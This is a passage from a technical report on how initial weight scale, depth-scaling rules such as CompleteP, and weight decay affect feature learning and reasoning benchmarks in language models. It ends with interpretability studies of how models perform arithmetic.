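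Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on two sets of photographs. In one, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. In the other, the task was to recognize blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. In both, labels based on the shortcut were better aligned with the empirical NTK than the true labels were. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so the predictions would be expected to match them, but the alignment with the NTK is separate evidence. Because the network was pretrained, its kernel already contained learned features, so this experiment does not show whether the kernel of a randomly initialized lazy network would also align better with the shortcut labels.

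The patched digits also show why better accuracy on images is weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. The patch rule is shorter than any plausible rule about the shapes of digits, and it scores 95% on new images from the same source as the training set. On the balanced test set, where half the images in each group have a patch, it scores 50%, which is chance.

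## Pretraining language models from smaller weights

Pretraining a language model means training a transformer to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. No single short rule can do this, but short rules exist for parts of the task, such as adding two numbers. The experiments on composed operations suggest that smaller initial weights might help a model find such rules. Whether to expect a benefit at this scale depends partly on which regime language models already train in.

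Under a strict definition in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), a network learns useful features only if its kernel becomes better aligned with the task during training. Tracking the kernel while a large model pretrains would take a great deal of compute, but the trained models contain good indirect evidence about whether its alignment improved.

Part of what language models learn in pretraining is how to represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with six to eight billion weights. After GPT-J's first layer, the vector for a number varies periodically with the number, mainly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A randomly initialized model lacks this pattern because each token starts with its own independent vector, so GPT-J must have learned it from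 text.

*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares very large initial weights with weights of the usual size. The initial weights again have standard deviation d^(−γ), and γ = 0.5 is the usual choice. The models had 180 million weights and were trained on 40 billion tokens. At γ = 0.1 and without weight decay, the embeddings of the 350 most frequent tokens were still nearly perpendicular after training, as random vectors are. At γ = 0.5 they had become more similar. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, the γ = 0.1 model scored 25.3%, about chance, and the γ = 0.5 model scored 33.4%.

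Language models with ordinary initial weights therefore already learn features, so they do not need smaller weights to avoid the lazy regime. Smaller initial weights may, however, change which features they learn and how quickly.

### Keeping every layer out of the lazy regime

µP keeps the features of each layer changing at the same rate as a network gets wider, but language models also get deeper. A transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through the whole model. If the number of layers L grows and nothing else changes, these additions accumulate. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared two remedies, multiplying each addition by 1/√L or by 1/L. With suitable learning rates, both keep the total change in the residual stream about the same at any depth.

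They differ in how nonlinear each layer remains. Suppose a layer has two weights u and v of size 1, and adds u·v·h to the stream when its input is h. This is the two-weight network from the start of the report. With 100 layers and h = 1, one update has these effects:

| L = 100 | Multiplier 1/√L | Multiplier 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.1 | 1 |
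| Change in output from moving one weight alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Extra change from the product of both movements | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The linear approximation leaves out the term in the last row. With 1/√L, that term becomes negligible as depth increases, so each layer becomes lazy with respect to its own weights even though the residual stream changes. With 1/L, the term stays as large as the linear part. Dey and colleagues therefore call the 1/L rule CompleteP, for "complete feature learning". CompleteP also specifies how to scale weight decay and the learning rates of layer normalization.

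They tested the rules on models with about 1.5 billion weights, not counting embeddings. One shape was well-proportioned, with 32 layers, and the other was very narrow, with 179 layers.

| | µP | 1/√L | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Computation saved relative to µP, 32 layers | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| Average accuracy on six language tasks, 32 layers | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
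| Validation loss, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Computation saved relative to µP, 179 layers | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |
| Average accuracy on six language tasks, 179 layers | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

The savings are large, but they don't measure the value of feature learning alone. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate on models with two layers and reused it on deeper ones. The best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers only under CompleteP, and they attribute µP's growing disadvantage to poor tuning at depth. The comparison with the 1/√L rule is more relevant to laziness, but that comparison also used a learning rate chosen for two layers. Dey and colleagues suggest that laziness and poor tuning are connected, because the best learning rate for a shallow model depends partly on the model's nonlinear behavior and stops being the best when that behavior fades.

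### Fine-tuning can be lazy when pretraining is not

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended the NTK to Adam and tested whether it describes fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It often did when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. For example, a model can classify a film review by choosing between "great" and "terrible" to complete "It was ...".

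Chizat and colleagues' condition for lazy training may explain this, because it is easier to meet when the initial output is close to the target, and a pretrained model can often make a reasonable guess at the missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not always follow the linear approximation, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can make it do so.

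In both studies, the kernel comes from the pretrained weights, so pretraining has already shaped its features. These features may already contain the structure that the new task needs, as with the Gaussian kernel that learned modular addition from transformed inputs. Successful lazy fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a language model could have learned the same task from its random initial features.

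### Smaller weights in larger models

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, pretrained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights on 36 billion tokens of web text, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. They compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. In the largest model, with a width of 2,048, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the typical initial weight by a factor of 45, from 0.022 to 0.0005. µP is less extreme because it starts only the output weights at γ = 1 and the hidden weights at γ = 0.5.

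Starting from smaller weights lowered the validation loss at every model size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters to 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to two standard components of transformers.

One is the normalization before each attention layer and MLP, which divides a vector by √(m + ε) to give its entries a typical size of 1. Here m is the average of the squared entries, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At γ = 1 and a width of 2,048, m is initially about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ at the embedding, roughly forty times smaller than the usual ε of 10⁻⁵. The constant then dominates, and the normalized entries have a typical size of only about 0.15. In the smallest model, with a width of 768, the typical size is about 0.38, so the distortion grows with width. At γ = 0.5 it is negligible in both models.

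Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss of the largest model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 and by about 0.001 at γ = 0.5. Since training can enlarge the vectors, ε probably matters most at the beginning.

The other component is attention. Language models tend to put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that the attention weights of each head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) have to add up to 1, so the head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. In the largest model, the average share on the first token was 0.11 higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5.

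Hang and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's vector. The gate lets a head contribute little without attending to the first token. With ε already lowered, gating reduced the loss by another 0.047 at γ = 1 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.5. The gates add about 150 million weights to the largest model, but this can't explain the difference, because the models at γ = 0.5 had gates too.

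Together, these figures imply that the advantage of small weights at 1.5 billion rises from 0.003 to about 0.08. Hang and colleagues estimate that, with both changes, γ = 1 helps as much as making the model about 79% larger. They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

As in the modular-addition transformers, smaller initial weights also raise the effective learning rate, which complicates the comparison. Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate for each model size, with no separate rates for different values of γ. The largest model's rate is 0.0002, so a typical Adam step is about 1% of an initial weight at γ = 0.5 and about 40% at γ = 1. Tuning the learning rate separately for each γ would show how much of the gain remains.

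### Why γ = 1 came out best

The loss fell as the weights shrank from γ = 0.5 to γ = 1, but rose again when they were smaller still. Hang and colleagues explain this by comparing the embedding with the total that all layers add to it at initialization.

An embedding of d entries has length of order d^(1/2 − γ). Normalization brings this to √d. An MLP then multiplies the vector by two random matrices, and each changes its length by a factor of about d^(1/2 − γ). The result has length d^(3/2 − 2γ). Dividing by the length of the embedding gives

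(total added by the layers) / (embedding) ≈ d^(1 − γ).

At a width of 2,048, the formula gives 45 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 1.2. When γ is well above 1, the layers initially pass the embedding on almost unchanged, and the model is slow to start transforming its input. Measurements followed the predicted dependence on γ, but the formula leaves out constant factors, and an extra factor of 5 would shift the value of γ at the balance point by about 0.2. The measured losses are therefore better evidence for γ = 1 than the derivation.

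### Simple structure first, richer structure later

Small initial weights made the units of small transformers condense, and Hang and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They measured the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. A matrix that stretches vectors equally along ten directions has a stable rank of 10, and one dominated by a single direction has a stable rank near 1.

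At γ = 1, the stable rank started high because the weights were random. It dropped steeply early in training and then climbed. While it was low, the rows of the matrices lined up in a few groups. At γ = 0.5, the stable rank also started high but declined only slowly, and no such groups appeared. Hang and colleagues infer that small weights make a model fit the data with as few rules as possible before it adds more complicated ones.

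As with condensation in small transformers, the early drop in stable rank may partly reflect smaller random weights rather than simpler learning. Suppose training adds a change in a single direction, with a singular value of 1, to a random 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. The stable rank falls from about 512 to about 2 at γ = 1 but stays near 512 at γ = 0.5. One could test whether both models learn simple structure first by subtracting the initial weights and computing the stable rank of the change.

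The later rise at γ = 1 is more informative because the random part is so small by then that the growing number of directions must come from what the model has learned.

### Reasoning, memory or a better model overall

Hang and colleagues report that small weights help most on tasks that require reasoning. The table gives scores for the 1.5-billion-weight models with both architectural changes.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chance | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
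|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | science questions | 25% | 27.28% | 29.01% |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | about 0% | 8.80% | 13.00% |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 25.32% | 27.11% |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 25% | 38.74% | 43.38% |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | varies | 28.18% | 29.50% |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 33% | 40.17% | 40.22% |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | about 0% | 2.70% | 7.60% |
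| MATH500 | competition mathematics | about 0% | 6.00% | 10.00% |
| Average | | | 22.15% | 24.98% |

(The paper prints 22.47% as the average for γ = 0.5, but the eight scores average 22.15%.)

No score fell, and the two mathematics scores rose a lot in relative terms. But TriviaQA, which is almost purely a test of memory, gained 4.2 points, nearly as many as GSM8K. BBH and SocialIQA, which Hang and colleagues class as reasoning tasks, gained 1.3 and 0.05 points. MMLU and ARC-C remained close to chance, so their scores are weak evidence about memory or reasoning. On MATH500, a gain of four points means 20 more correct answers out of 500.

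This looks more like a better model overall than a shift from memory to reasoning. But in the small transformers of Yao and colleagues, small weights made the network learn an addition task much faster than it learned a set of random answers. To separate the two explanations in language models, one could train a larger model at γ = 0.5 until it has the same loss as the model at γ = 1. If small weights favor reasoning, the model at γ = 1 should do better on mathematics but no better on trivia.

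Hang and colleagues also compared the two models token by token on 4 billion tokens of validation text. For each token, they divided the difference between the models' probabilities for the correct token by the average of those probabilities, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.4. Predictions for most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, while a minority improved substantially. The gains were largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller for the most difficult ones, many of which are rare symbols or fragments that neither model can predict.

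They interpret the tokens in the middle as those that require reasoning from context. Their example is a short derivation about a quadratic function, in which the slope and the critical point became more predictable. But difficulty alone can't show that a token requires reasoning. The name of a minor historical figure may be as hard to predict as the next step of a derivation, but predicting it takes memory rather than reasoning.

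### Weight decay can do much of the same work

The 2025 paper on complexity control reports larger improvements, but Hang and colleagues changed two settings together. For models with 0.9 billion weights, they raised γ from 0.5 to 1 and the weight decay from 0.1 to 1. After pretraining on 600 billion tokens and fine-tuning, the GSM8K score was 40.2% instead of 21.8%. For models with 2.4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, the score was 63.8% instead of 52.8%. In that comparison, they raised γ only from 0.5 to 0.58, which roughly halves the initial weights, but again raised the weight decay tenfold.

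Their experiments with 180 million weights varied the two settings separately. The table shows the average score over eight benchmarks.

| Weight decay | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% | 31.1% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 35.4% | 35.8% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.2% |

Strong weight decay raised the score at every γ and made the initial size of the weights almost irrelevant. Even the model with γ = 0.1, which scored at chance on HellaSwag without weight decay, reached 36.1% with it. The weights of all five models shrank to a similar overall size. Weight decay also reduced the effect of initial size in sparse regression.

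Weight decay therefore probably produced much of the improvement in the larger models of 2025. The 2026 experiments are better evidence for the effect of initialization itself, since they vary γ without deliberately changing the weight decay. Very small weights also caused sudden jumps in the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. At a weight decay of 1, that model's average score was 50.4% with γ = 1 and 50.9% with γ = 0.58.

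Much of the benefit in the smaller of these two models appeared only after fine-tuning. At 0.9 billion weights, the two versions scored 1.9% and 2.4% on GSM8K after pretraining, and 21.8% and 40.2% after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Hang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning was lazy, but if it was, the difference must come from features that the models had already learned in pretraining.

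### Learned features without a general rule

Neither paper by Hang and colleagues identifies a circuit behind the gains, and better scores alone do not show that a model has found a compact algorithm. Arithmetic is the best place to look for such an algorithm, because the rule is known and researchers have traced how several language models produce their answers. These models have clearly learned features, so studying them can also show whether feature learning is enough to produce a compact algorithm.

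The "bag of heuristics" suggests that it is not. Nikankin and colleagues tested their explanation by switching off all the units that implement one heuristic, such as those that respond to an even first number. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. It stayed above zero because each answer relies on several heuristics and some units miss cases they should cover.

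Llama3-8B's mistakes are consistent with this. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic units, on average, than the problems it got right, but those units' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. If the model used a general rule, there would be no reason for its accuracy to depend on how well partial patterns add up for a particular pair of numbers.

A model might start with heuristics and later replace them with a rule, as networks appear to do when they grok. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when the model first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristics in the final model appeared gradually. In every copy, switching off 25 units per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign that the model used a different method early on or switched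 to a rule late in training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reach a more favorable conclusion from some of the same models. They argue that these models add by rotation, like the small transformers trained on modular addition. Each number has a position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that records its approximate size. For 37 + 85, the circle of period 10 gives a last digit of 2, the circle of period 100 gives 22, and the line gives a total above 100, which together determine the answer, 122.

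To test this, they replaced GPT-J's internal vector for a number with a reconstruction from these nine coordinates. The reconstruction raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J's attention copies both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

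The two accounts partly describe the same units. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a unit that responds when the sum ends in 2 as implementing a heuristic about remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as following a pattern of period 10. A single algorithm would differ from a collection of patterns by including a step that multiplies the waves for the two numbers to get the wave for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs perform this multiplication, but they could not isolate it.

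Even if they are right, the method is not a compact algorithm for addition in general. GPT-J correctly answered only 80.5% of addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, though Llama3.1-8B reached 98.0%. The analysis also covers only numbers that the model represents as a single token. GPT-J splits many numbers above 361 into several tokens, so it needs an additional procedure to add them. For integer division and for multiplication by 1.5, the nine coordinates captured less of what the model uses than a generic summary of the same size did.

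Heuristics can still be quite general. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important units were the same in all three formats, and they mostly responded to similar patterns. Yet the 8-billion-weight model got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written as equations, 65.3% as word problems and 96.9% as code. A model with one reliable multiplication rule that it could apply in any format should not show such gaps.

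Naganna and colleagues attribute the failures to the state of the shared units, because copying their activations from a successful format into a failed one usually corrected the answer. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 units per layer worked more than 97% of the time. But they copied activations from layer 16 onward, and a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's internal vector by layer 19, so the copied activations may have carried a finished answer rather than repaired the calculation. Their control, copying from a problem with different numbers, can't rule this out because those activations would carry a different answer.

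Feature learning is therefore not sufficient for a compact algorithm. A model can change its features enough to represent numbers on circles, reuse the same units for equations and code, and still multiply correctly in one format and fail in another. None of these circuit studies varied the initialization, so smaller initial weights might still lead to a more general method. Tracing arithmetic in two models that differ only in γ would show whether the higher GSM8K score at γ = 1 comes from a better method of calculation or better interpretation of the word problems.
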